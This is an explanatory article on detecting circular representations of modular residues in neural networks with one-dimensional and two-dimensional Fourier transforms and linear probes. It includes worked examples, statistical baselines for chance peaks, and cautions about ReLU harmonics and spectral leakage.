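# Testing for circular representations of residues with linear probes and one-dimensional Fourier transforms

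## Residues, circles and the two measurements

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on remainders. Dividing an integer by a fixed whole number n, the modulus, leaves a remainder between 0 and n − 1, called the integer's residue and written r. A clock face has modulus 12, with the 12 at the top standing for residue 0. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves residue 2. Small neural networks that learn sums of this kind often arrange the residues around a circle in their internal activity, like the hours on a dial, and large language models do something similar with ordinary numbers. Researchers can test for such a circle with a Fourier transform or a linear readout, both of which take little compute.

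The tests start from a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A neuron adds up its inputs with learned weights to get its pre-activation, then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to get its activation. In language models, the columns are often coordinates of the vector that one layer passes to the next, and the tests work the same way. The tests check whether the network represents the residue as an angle somewhere in those columns, rather than in some other form or not at all.

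### Adding by turning

On a 12-hour dial, residue r sits at 30° times r. More generally, a wave with frequency k repeats k times over the n residues, and its period T = n/k is the number of steps per repeat. Residue r then sits at angle 2πkr/n, with coordinates cos(2πkr/n) and sin(2πkr/n). Activations form a circular representation if they contain a plane in which the residues sit at these angles.

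The frequency k determines the order of the hours around the circle. At k = 1 they appear in their usual order. At k = 5 each hour moves the hand by 150°, and reading around the circle gives 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Each hour still has its own point, but neighbours are five hours apart. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that, when k and n share no factor, the step between neighbours is the number that leaves residue 1 when multiplied by k (here 5 × 5 = 25). At k = 3, which shares a factor with 12, hours 0, 4 and 8 all land on one point, so an hour's position gives only its remainder on division by 4. With a prime modulus, no two residues land on the same point. Frequencies k and n − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so only frequencies up to n/2 need to be counted.

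A circle suits modular addition because adding residues adds angles, and full turns drop out for free. At k = 1, 8 o'clock is 240° and 6 o'clock is 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network has coordinates to work with, though, and no angles as such, so it needs the angle-sum identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

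If 8 o'clock is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 o'clock is (−1, 0), the first line gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is 2 o'clock.

These identities require products, but a purely linear step can only add the two points, not multiply one input by another. For 8 and 6 o'clock, the sum is (−1.5, −0.87), which lies at 210°, halfway between the two hours and at half the wanted angle of 420°. Points for opposite hours cancel, leaving no angle at all. The sums 3 + 9 and 2 + 8 should give residues 0 and 10, but both pairs of points add up to (0, 0), so the vector sum alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

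Accounts of small networks differ on what signal reaches the neurons. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares two of them. In one, the signal already contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle. In the other, it contains only the vector sum, and the neurons' nonlinearity does the mixing. The paper defines a simple neuron as one whose pre-activation is a cosine in a plus a cosine in b at the same frequency, where a and b are the operands, the two numbers being added.

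### The modulus-113 network

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) credits Liu and colleagues (2022) with first finding that one-layer transformers generalise on modular addition when they learn circular representations. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has attention heads that move information between positions in the input and neurons that then process the information at each position. A year later, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which became the standard test case.

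Their network takes a, b and an equals sign as input and computes a + b modulo 113. Each operand is encoded as a list of 113 numbers, with a one at the position of its value and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in this input marks 7 as a neighbour of 8, so the network must learn any circle during training. It turns each operand into a 128-dimensional vector, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a single layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. At the equals sign's position, it outputs 113 scores, one for each candidate answer c.

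Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 passes with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 passes, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The tester's full table for this network has 12,769 rows and 512 columns.

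The reconstructed algorithm adds residues as angles on a circle. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the operands' angles, and the attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The output weights then give each candidate c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks when c is the right answer.

One frequency would in principle be enough, since 113 is prime, but some wrong candidates would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. At k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates them easily. The trained network used five frequencies, and its error rose sharply when the researchers deleted any one of them from the output.

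### Two tests, one regression

The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, takes one column at a time. Suppose a neuron has the values x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, one for each residue. The one-dimensional DFT splits this list into waves of whole-number frequency, with

X(k) = Σ xᵣ · e^(−2πikr/n), summed over r from 0 to n − 1,

and the squared size of X(k) measures how strong the wave of frequency k is. Divide the strength at k (counted together with its mirror image n − k) by the total over all frequencies except zero, and the result is the power share: the fraction of the neuron's variance, with its mean removed, that lies at frequency k.

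A linear probe uses all the columns together. The tester freezes the network and fits a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, to a chosen target. To look for a circle, the tester fits one probe to cos(2πkr/n) and another to sin(2πkr/n). The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the target's variance. A perfect fit scores 1, and predicting the target's mean every time scores 0.

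When each neuron has one value per residue, the two tests are the same kind of regression run in opposite directions. The DFT's power share at frequency k is the R² from regressing a neuron's values on the cosine and sine at that frequency. The probe predicts the cosine and sine from the neurons. The power share therefore measures how much of a neuron's activation is a wave at that frequency, while the probe measures how well the wave can be read out of the activations, so either can be high while the other is low.

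Three invented neurons on the clock show how far apart the answers can be. Let θ be the angle of the hour at k = 1, and let u run through 1, 0, −1, 0 over and over as the hours advance, which is a wave of frequency 3. Neuron A has the value cos θ + 10u, neuron B has sin θ + 10u, and neuron C has just 10u. The variance of cos θ over the twelve hours is 0.5 and that of 10u is 50, so the power share at k = 1 is about 1% in A and B and zero in C. A spectrum would show a tall peak at frequency 3 and next to nothing at frequency 1. But A − C is cos θ and B − C is sin θ, with no error at all, and a probe that has found those weights scores R² = 1. (The share cannot be zero in every neuron if a probe is to succeed, since no weighted sum of the columns can contain a wave that all of them lack.)

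The opposite mismatch, high Fourier power with a failed linear probe, occurs in real networks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) compares the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10. Yet a linear classifier trained to predict each number's residue modulo 10, its last digit, did well on the transformer's embeddings and no better than chance on the LSTM's. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the ten groups overlapped.

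Researchers now run both tests on language models, where no modulus is built into the task and the periods mostly follow decimal notation. Kantamneni and Tegmark took a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations across the integers up to 360 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also fitted the activations with a straight line plus sines and cosines, which they call a helix. This fit predicts activations from waves, so its direction of prediction is closer to the DFT's than to a probe's.

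In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for the sine and cosine of a sum, one probe for each, at every period from 1 to 150. They could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the AI company behind some of that work, gives the example of 17. The model places it on several circles at once, at position 1 for modulus 2, position 2 for modulus 5, position 7 for modulus 10 and position 17 for modulus 100. For modulus 2, the circle is just two points on a line, because the sine at period 2 is zero for every integer.

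### Four claims

Papers on this subject, and readers of them, slide easily between four statements of rising strength. They need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that **a periodic signal is present**. A peak in a DFT supports little more than this. If every neuron in a network had the value cos θ or some multiple of it, 100% of every neuron's power would be at k = 1, but 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock would look identical because the cosine is zero at both. Linear probes would score 1 for the cosine and 0 for the sine.

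The next claim is that **the residue can be recovered**, meaning that some readout returns r from the activations, including on inputs not used to fit it. This claim does not specify how the activations are arranged. If each of twelve neurons fires for a different hour of the clock, the hour is easy to recover, but every hour is equally far from every other. A linear map can project those twelve points onto a perfect circle in the usual order or in any other order. A plane that meets the definition of a circular representation therefore exists here almost automatically.

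The stronger claim that **the geometry is a circle** must mean that the activations themselves match one circular order better than the alternatives, so that a readout fitted on some residues puts the others in their correct positions on the circle.

The strongest claim is that **the network uses the circle** to compute its answer. If it does, shifting the angle inside the network shifts the answer to match. But a network can represent a circle without using it for a given calculation. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year on a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that, to get the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 using its decimal circles, rather than going halfway round the circle of months, and converts the resulting 14 to February in later layers.

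Models also differ in how much they rely on periodic signals. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a set of directions in which swapping the activations of two problems swaps the answers. They then kept only the eleven directions that best matched Fourier waves. These recovered 84% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used a similar progression of four claims for two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models: decodability, shape, ownership and causal use. Ownership, the unfamiliar one, concerns whether a shape belongs to the quantity being probed or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows entirely from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that a probe finds for the last digit may belong to that partial product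 instead. The researchers judged each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing separately.

Without preprocessing, 89% of the 1,620 combinations counted as decodable, on a lenient standard that requires only that the average activations for different values differ by more than chance. Kumar and colleagues could fit a shape to 1,457 combinations, pooled over all preprocessing settings, and a plain circle was the best candidate in just four. The best candidate was usually a helix whose radius changes with the number. The components of this helix include a cosine and a sine, so a probe for those two targets could score well without distinguishing the helix from a circle. Of the 1,330 combinations that went through the whole procedure, 46 passed all four tests. Kumar and colleagues consider that count conservative because a combination has to clear every threshold in turn.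 Much of the loss came at the ownership test, where 81% of the shapes turned out to be inherited from a related quantity.

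## Taking the DFT of a neuron and reading its spectrum

A computer takes a DFT in a line or two, but a small modulus is easy enough to work by hand. Suppose the modulus is 6 and a neuron has the values 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 3 for residues 0 to 5. (A neuron that receives two operands has n² values, so the tester must first hold one operand fixed or transform along both.)

The first step is to subtract the mean, which is 3, leaving 4, 2, −2, −2, −2 and 0. The mean doesn't help distinguish one residue from another, but it can be large because ReLU activations are never negative. In a cosine passed through a ReLU, it accounts for about 40% of the mean squared value.

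The next step, for each frequency k, is to multiply the list by a cosine wave and add up the products, then do the same with a sine wave. At k = 1 the angle advances by 60° per residue, so the cosine values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. The cosine products add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, and the sine products add up to 1.73. Apart from a sign, these two sums are the real and imaginary parts of X(1), and their squares add up to 84.

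| Frequency k | Cosine sum | Sine sum | Squared size | Folded with n − k | Power share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1.73 | 84 | 168 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 12 | 24 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Frequencies 5 and 4 mirror 1 and 2, so folding them in doubles the squared sizes at 1 and 2. When the modulus is even, the middle frequency n/2 has no partner and counts once. The folded column adds to 192, which is n times the sum of the squared deviations (6 × 32). This equality is Parseval's theorem, which holds for any list and gives a quick way to check the folding for mistakes. Dividing each entry by 192 gives the power shares.

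The two sums also give the wave's amplitude and phase, which the power share leaves out. Here the amplitude is 2√84/6, or about 3.1, and the wave peaks at 11°, a little under a fifth of the way from residue 0 to residue 1. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed both numbers for every neuron of a two-layer network with modulus 23, but they transformed the weights instead of the activations. When each operand is a one-hot vector, the weight from each of its n possible values is what that value adds to the neuron's pre-activation, so the spectrum of the weights can be read the same way.

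### From one neuron to a layer

Researchers usually summarise a layer's hundreds of columns in one of two ways. They either add up the power at each frequency over all columns, which gives columns with large values more weight, or label each neuron with its strongest frequency and count the labels.

Nanda and colleagues examined the embedding of their modulus-113 network by running a DFT along the 113 residues in each of the 128 embedding dimensions. They then combined the results across dimensions into one number per frequency, for k = 1 to 56. Six frequencies stood out and the rest were negligible. Only five of the six, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, played a significant part later in the network. The sixth is present in the embedding but has little effect on the answer.

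Pooling also evens out noise. In 128 independent columns of noise, each of the 56 frequencies would hold close to 1/56 of the total power, or 1.8%, and the largest would typically hold a little over 2%. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the pooled spectrum of their random initial embeddings had roughly similar power at all frequencies. By the end of training, power had dropped almost to zero at all but three to five frequencies.

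Labelling works well when each neuron has one dominant frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a network of 2,944 neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 47. After training, the top frequency held nearly all of the power in every neuron's weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) calls the top frequency's share of the power "maximum normalized power" and compares its values before and after training. To explain such clean results, He and colleagues use a simplified version of their network, in which the frequency with the best starting size and phase in each neuron outgrows the rest.

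Neurons commonly end up with a single frequency, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task need not produce this result. Each neuron's frequency label should therefore come with the share of power at that frequency. Otherwise a neuron with 40% of its power at one frequency and 38% at another is counted the same as one with 99% at its top frequency.

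A neuron's top frequency and phases can preserve much of what a network has learned. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with modulus 97, some of them on data with up to 30% of the answers corrupted. Swaroop then measured each neuron's top frequency and phases and rebuilt the network from ideal waves with those values. At the highest corruption level, the trained networks got 0.40% of the sums outside the training set right, and the rebuilt ones got 95.8%. Rebuilding from random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1 in 97, so the procedure was not supplying the answers itself. It also worked with three other nonlinearities, but failed with a fifth, tanh.

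Neither summary includes phase, so the neurons labelled k could all follow the same cosine, in which case they don't form a circle. Two waves of frequency k span a plane unless their phases are equal or differ by exactly half a turn. In He and colleagues' network, the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly around the circle.

A power share also doesn't measure how much a neuron's values vary, so a neuron whose values differ only in the sixth decimal place can have a share of 100%. When Swaroop used a quadratic nonlinearity, about 47% of the neurons had input weights of practically zero, and their meaningless phases lowered the correlation between input and output phases from above 0.999 to 0.940. Such neurons should be removed before labelling.

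Some papers summarize the spectrum with a concentration score, which can depend on the phase of the wave. He et al. use a version of the inverse participation ratio that divides the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients by the square of the total power. Because they enter the cosine and sine coefficients separately, a pure wave that lines up with the cosine scores 1, while the same wave shifted by 45° scores 0.5. Adding the two squared coefficients first, as the power share does, removes this dependence on phase.

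### When a second peak is not a second feature

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is a perfect cosine at frequency k. ReLU cuts off the negative half, and what remains is no longer a pure wave. With θ for the angle 2πkr/n, it is

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

A wave of amplitude A has variance A²/2, so the term at the original frequency, k, contributes 0.125. The total variance is 1/4 − 1/π², or about 0.149, with 84% at k, 15% at 2k and 0.6% at 4k. A tester who sees the 15% peak could easily report that the neuron responds to two frequencies, although its input contained only one.

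The split depends on where the neuron switches on. A neuron with a large positive bias never reaches zero and keeps its pure cosine. With a negative bias it fires on a smaller part of the circle, and more power moves into the multiples of k. These are the shares for a large modulus:

| Part of the circle where the neuron is active | Share at k | Share at 2k | Share at 3k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
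| All of it | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| One third | 61% | 30% | 8% |

The half-active neuron would narrowly miss an 85% cutoff on its top frequency. Nanda and colleagues used an 85% cutoff for their neurons, and 433 of the 512 cleared it. But their fit covered both operands and allowed squares and products of the waves, which include the doubled frequency.

Folding makes these extra peaks harder to match to the frequencies they come from. In the modulus-113 network, doubling k = 41 gives 82, which appears in the spectrum at 113 − 82 = 31. The doubles of 14, 35, 42 and 52 appear at 28, 43, 29 and 9.

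The simplest remedy is to transform the pre-activations, before the ReLU acts. Phase also helps, because the doubled wave that a ReLU creates always peaks where the main wave peaks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers with modulus 59 and found that in around 84% of the neurons the second-strongest frequency was twice the strongest (for k = 22, the second peak is at 59 − 44 = 15). The ReLU could not have produced this doubled wave, because it was already present in the pre-activations and had a trough where the main wave peaked.

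These transformers rely on the vector sum of the two operands' points, and Yip and colleagues show that the doubled wave also helps the network by raising the correct answer's score in just the cases where that sum vanishes. The wave is small, though, because in the network they studied most closely, the main frequency alone explained over 96% of the pre-activation variance in most neurons. A peak at 2k may thus be a by-product of the ReLU or something the network uses, and its height alone isn't enough to tell which.

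Peaks at odd multiples of k usually point to a different shape. A square wave, which jumps between two levels, has 81% of its variance at k, 9% at 3k and 3% at 5k. Swaroop found input weights close to this shape in ReLU networks. In the wider networks, the coefficients at 3k and 5k reached 0.22 and 0.07 of the coefficient at k, or about 5% and 0.5% of its power. He et al. started each neuron with a single frequency and saw small values grow at the same odd multiples in the input weights.

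A language model neuron that fired only for numbers ending in 0 would have, over the numbers 0 to 999, 22% of its variance at each of the periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, and the remaining 11% at period 2. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 could therefore come from one last-digit detector rather than three separate circles. Fu and colleagues account for this by measuring period-10 power as the total power at all the frequencies that a pattern repeating every ten numbers can contain.

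### Peaks that arise by chance

Some frequency has to come out on top, even in a list of random numbers. With an odd modulus there are m = (n − 1)/2 frequencies after folding. If the values are independent Gaussian noise, every way of dividing the variance among the m frequencies is equally likely, as when someone breaks a stick into m pieces at random. The expected size of the largest piece is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)/m.

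Only one frequency can hold more than half the variance, so when x is at least one half, the probability that the top share exceeds x is m(1 − x)^(m−1). For n = 7 and a cutoff of 85%, this gives 3 × 0.15² = 6.75%.

| Modulus n | Frequencies m | Expected top share of noise | Noise neurons above 85%, out of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 512 |
| 5 | 2 | 75% | 154 |
| 7 | 3 | 61% | 35 |
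| 11 | 5 | 46% | 1 |
| 23 | 11 | 27% | 0 |
| 113 | 56 | 8% | 0 |

With modulus 3, every list that is not constant is a perfect wave of frequency 1, so every non-constant neuron passes the test. With modulus 7, noise alone would produce about 35 strongly periodic neurons out of 512. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network with modulus 7 and 50 neurons, about half of which developed a dominant frequency. Whether that is more than noise would produce depends on the cutoff for "dominant". If the cutoff were half the variance, 3 × 0.5² = 75% of pure-noise neurons would qualify.

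Statisticians call the strongest frequency's share of the variance Fisher's g. *Robust detection of periodic time series measured from biological systems* describes a test in which a large g is evidence against the hypothesis that the series is only noise. *Spectral Analysis of Sequence Variability in Basic-Helix-loop-helix (bHLH) Protein Domains* reports that with 49 data points, the largest peak must hold more than 24% of the variance to be significant at the 5% level. A larger modulus lowers this threshold, to about 12% for 113 residues. The 12% threshold applies to a single neuron chosen in advance. Among 512 noise neurons, about 26 would pass it, and the threshold must be raised to about 21% to reduce the chance of any false positives to 5%.

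Swaroop's periodicity score divides the largest Fourier coefficient by the average one. At modulus 97, a pure cosine would score 48, and random values score between 2 and 3. The trained neurons split into a group above 7.5 and a group below 5, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered. Setting the low group's outputs to zero changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. A gap in the distribution, confirmed by such a check, is a better basis for a cutoff than a round number like 85%.

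Real activations are rarely Gaussian, so the safest baseline is a shuffle test. We randomly reassign the neuron's n values to the residues and recompute the top share, repeating this at least a thousand times. We then count how often a shuffled list's top share is at least as large as the real one's. *Permutation test for periodicity in short time series data* takes this approach to biological measurements, where series are often very short. For a pooled spectrum, every column should get the same shuffle, because neurons in a layer often resemble one another and shuffling them separately would make the noise look flatter than it is.

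The shuffle test also fails when the modulus n is very small. When n is prime, shifting all the residues by a constant, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number, leaves the top share unchanged. With n = 7, 42 of the 5,040 possible shuffles do this, so even a perfect cosine's top share is matched or exceeded in at least 1 shuffle in 120. With n = 5 the limit is 1 in 6, so no single neuron can reach the usual 5% significance level. Evidence at these moduli has to come from many neurons together or from a different kind of test.

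### Ranges that do not fit, and trends

The DFT treats the list as circular, with the last value next to the first. This is correct for residues mod n, because 0 follows n − 1. For ordinary numbers in a language model, it is an assumption that causes two kinds of false reading.

If a wave does not fit the range a whole number of times, its power spreads across several frequencies, an effect called spectral leakage. Fu and colleagues transform the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, add up the power over dimensions and divide by the median across frequencies. Periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, so each of those waves falls exactly on one frequency. A wave of period 3 repeats 333⅓ times, so about 68% of its power lands at k = 333, 17% at k = 334, and the rest at frequencies on both sides. Its peak would therefore be about a third lower than that of an equally strong period-5 wave, in a spectrum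 that already favours decimal periods.

Dropping the last number fixes this case because 999 is divisible by 3, but period 10 then no longer divides the range evenly. A range of 360 numbers is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, so it works for all of those periods. For a single suspected period, regressing each column on the cosine and sine of exactly that period is even easier and doesn't require a DFT.

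*2 digit subtraction* studies a one-layer transformer that subtracts numbers from 0 to 99. The strongest frequencies in its spectra were 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 repeats per step, and many peaks had "feet", meaning extra power in the frequencies right beside them. Leakage may partly explain the feet, since a frequency of 0.33 corresponds to a period close to 3, which does not divide 100. But feet also appear when a wave's height changes slowly across the range, which would be a real property of the model. Either way, the feet were not negligible. When the author replaced the model's internal signals with fitted curves, leaving out the feet raised the loss more than tenfold.

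A linear trend can also be mistaken for a circle. Many neurons in language models respond to the size of a number, and a neuron whose activation rises in a straight line does not represent a circle. But the DFT treats its input as periodic, so the line becomes a sawtooth with one tooth per period. Its power share at frequency k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% at k = 1, 15% at k = 2 and 7% at k = 3. The 61% easily passes a shuffle test, because a straight line is far from random order. The trend can be distinguished from a circle by its spectrum, which declines smoothly from k = 1 instead of having an isolated peak.

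In the two-digit subtraction study, some neurons had output weights dominated by a frequency of 0.01, or one cycle over the hundred numbers. The author traced this peak to the model's linear features. For the signals entering the neurons, the author used the usual fix of fitting a straight line to each signal and subtracting it before taking the spectrum. One neuron that was almost entirely linear then showed only weak peaks at the three main frequencies.

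Subtracting a line distorts low frequencies. It removes 61% of the variance of a sine wave that completes one cycle over the range, because the wave overlaps heavily with a straight line, but almost none of the variance of a cosine at the same frequency. A circle at k = 1 would therefore look badly squashed. At k = 33 the loss is under 0.1%. So it makes sense to remove the trend when looking for short periods in ordinary numbers, but not when the list covers the residues of a true modular task.

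### Why high and low frequency mean nothing for a prime modulus

With a prime modulus, a neuron at k = 52 is no more intricate than one at k = 1, because the frequency depends on the order in which the tester lists the residues. This differs from sound and images, where a high frequency means fast change and fine detail.

If we list the values of a k = 14 neuron in the modulus-113 network for the residues 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on, wrapping around at 113, each step advances the wave by 14 × 8 = 112 parts in 113 of a full turn. This is the same as going back by one part, so in the new order the neuron is a smooth wave that completes one cycle. The other four frequencies move too: 35 becomes 54, 41 becomes 11, 42 becomes 3 and 52 becomes 36. The reordering moves the power shares to different frequencies but does not change their sizes.

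The original order of the residues has no special role in the task. Multiplying every residue by 8 turns a correct sum into another correct sum, since 8a + 8b = 8(a + b), and the network's inputs have no built-in order. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses this kind of relabelling to compare neurons from a plain multilayer network and two kinds of transformer, all with modulus 59. The neurons' curves look unrelated in the original order, but each becomes a wave of frequency 1 after relabelling.

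Trained networks show no general preference among frequencies either. He and colleagues found all 11 possible frequencies in their modulus-23 network. Swaroop's neurons were spread roughly evenly over the 48 frequencies available at modulus 97, and the main frequencies in Yip and colleagues' transformers were also roughly uniform across networks. Relabelling preserves relations between frequencies, since doubling k and then multiplying by 8 gives the same result as multiplying by 8 and then doubling. A peak at 2k therefore stays at twice the main frequency after any such relabelling.

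When the modulus n is composite, the multiplier must share no factor with n, so relabelling can interchange fewer frequencies. On the 12-hour clock, it can turn frequency 1 into frequency 5, but it can't turn either into frequency 3, which puts several hours at the same point. Ordinary numbers in a language model can't be relabelled because their order is fixed. Since 8 comes just after 7, a component with period 100 changes slowly along the number line, while one with period 2 flips at every step.

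## Two inputs: telling an operand from the sum

In a network that adds two residues, each neuron has n² values, one for every pair (a, b). The quickest way to get a single list for a one-dimensional DFT is to fix b and vary a over the residues, but the resulting spectrum cannot show whether the neuron represents a or a + b.

Consider two neurons with the same frequency k, and write w for 2πk/n, the angle that each step adds:

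A = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

B = cos(w(a + b) + φ)

Neuron A contains a cosine in *a* and a cosine in *b*, but none in their sum. Neuron B has the same value for all pairs with the same sum, so it already carries the answer. When the tester fixes *b*, the cosine in *b* in neuron A becomes a constant, which disappears when the mean is subtracted. In neuron B, *wb* becomes a constant phase shift. Both slices are therefore perfect cosines in *a*, with 100% of their power at *k*.

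*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* plots slices of this kind, with b held at 5. After relabelling, every neuron plotted is a wave of frequency 1. A neuron like B would have given the same curve, so the paper's evidence for simple neurons comes from its fits over all input pairs rather than from these plots.

### Moving b and watching the phase

The phase of the peak distinguishes the two neurons if the tester takes slices at more than one value of b. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1 and φ = 0, neuron A's slice peaks at a = 0 for every b. Neuron B's slice peaks at a = 0 when b = 0, at a = 9 when b = 3 and at a = 6 when b = 6. In general, B's phase shifts by w each time b increases by 1, while A's phase does not change.

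Moving b one step at a time is safest. With k = 3 on the clock, going from b = 0 to b = 4 turns B's phase through a full circle, so the peak seems not to have moved.

Some neurons contain both a wave in a and a wave in the sum. If the wave in a is larger, the phase swings back and forth as b changes, without completing a circle. If the wave in the sum is larger, the phase completes the circle, but at an uneven speed.

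The two neurons also differ after the ReLU. In neuron A, the term cos(wb + φ) acts as a bias on the slice. Where it equals 1, the input to the ReLU never goes negative and the slice is a pure wave. As the term falls, the share at k drops, as it does with any lower bias. At −1 the neuron outputs zero for every a, so a tester who chose that b would record a dead neuron. In neuron B, changing b shifts the slice sideways but doesn't change its shape.

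### Transforming along both operands

A two-dimensional DFT uses the whole grid at once:

X(p, q) = Σ x(a, b) · e^(−2πi(pa + qb)/n), summed over all a and b.

Each component of the two-dimensional Fourier transform has a pair of frequencies, p along a and q along b. Neuron A's power is split equally between (k, 0) and (0, k), while all of neuron B's power is at (k, k). A wave in the difference a − b would appear at (k, −k), which is stored in code as (k, n − k). Even at modulus 113 the grid is small, so there is little reason to analyze only slices of it.

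In two dimensions, folding should combine (p, q) only with its mirror image, (−p, −q). Folding each axis separately would also combine (k, k) with (k, −k), making the sum indistinguishable from the difference.

The same problem arises when researchers describe the grid with products of sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues did. The product cos(wa)cos(wb) is half a wave in the sum and half a wave in the difference, so its size alone doesn't favour either. The signs decide. For k = 14, Nanda and colleagues took the weighted sum of activations that feeds the cosine part of the output, and got

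44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The two coefficients are nearly equal and the sign between them is negative, so this is a wave in a + b with amplitude 44.1 plus a wave in a − b with amplitude 0.5. If the sign were positive, the larger wave would be in a − b.

### Averaging over pairs with the same sum

As a shortcut for testing dependence on the sum, a tester can average the neuron over the n pairs that share each sum s, then run a one-dimensional DFT on the n averages. This works before the ReLU. Averaging leaves neuron B unchanged. In neuron A, a and b = s − a each take every residue once, so both cosines average to zero and the n averages are all equal.

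After the ReLU, neuron A is no longer flat. A standard identity turns its pre-activation into a product:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

For pairs with the same sum, the second factor is constant apart from a possible change of sign when the sum wraps past n, which the first factor makes up for. The first factor runs through a whole cosine, positive half the time and negative half the time. The ReLU keeps the half where the product is positive, whichever sign the second factor has. For a large modulus the average is therefore

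(2/π) · |cos(ws/2 + φ)|.

The absolute value of a cosine peaks twice per turn, so this curve repeats k times over the n sums, as a wave of frequency k would. About 95% of its variance is at k and 4% at 2k, compared with 84% at k for neuron B after the same treatment. By power share, the neuron that received no information about the sum therefore looks like the better sum neuron.

What gives A away is how little of it survives the averaging. The averaged curve holds 11% of neuron A's variance after the ReLU, against 100% for neuron B. The two-dimensional DFT shows where the rest is (these are shares for a large modulus and no bias):

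| Component | Place in the 2D DFT | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operands | (k, 0) and (0, k) | 100% | 74.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum | (k, k) | 0% | 10.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Difference | (k, −k) | 0% | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubled operands | (2k, 0) and (0, 2k) | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubled sum | (2k, 2k) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 15.1% |
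| Everything else | | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

### How the ReLU makes the sum

The 10.9% in that table is a real wave in a + b, not a measurement artefact. The ReLU creates it, and a network can build its answer from it. Yip and colleagues worked out how transformers do this when their attention is constant and so passes on only the vector sum of the two operands' points.

Their argument splits the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part only halves the waves in a and b. The absolute value produces the sum, because it turns cos(ws/2 + φ), which has half the wanted frequency, into a curve that repeats at the full frequency. The phase doubles along with the frequency, so the new wave is cos(ws + 2φ).

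In a single neuron, the wave in the sum is smaller than the waves in a and b, and the output weights extract it. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a neuron with input phase φ has an output weight for candidate c close to cos(wc + 2φ), and a straight-line fit of output phase against twice the input phase has R² above 0.99. The same doubling appears in the two-layer networks of He and colleagues.

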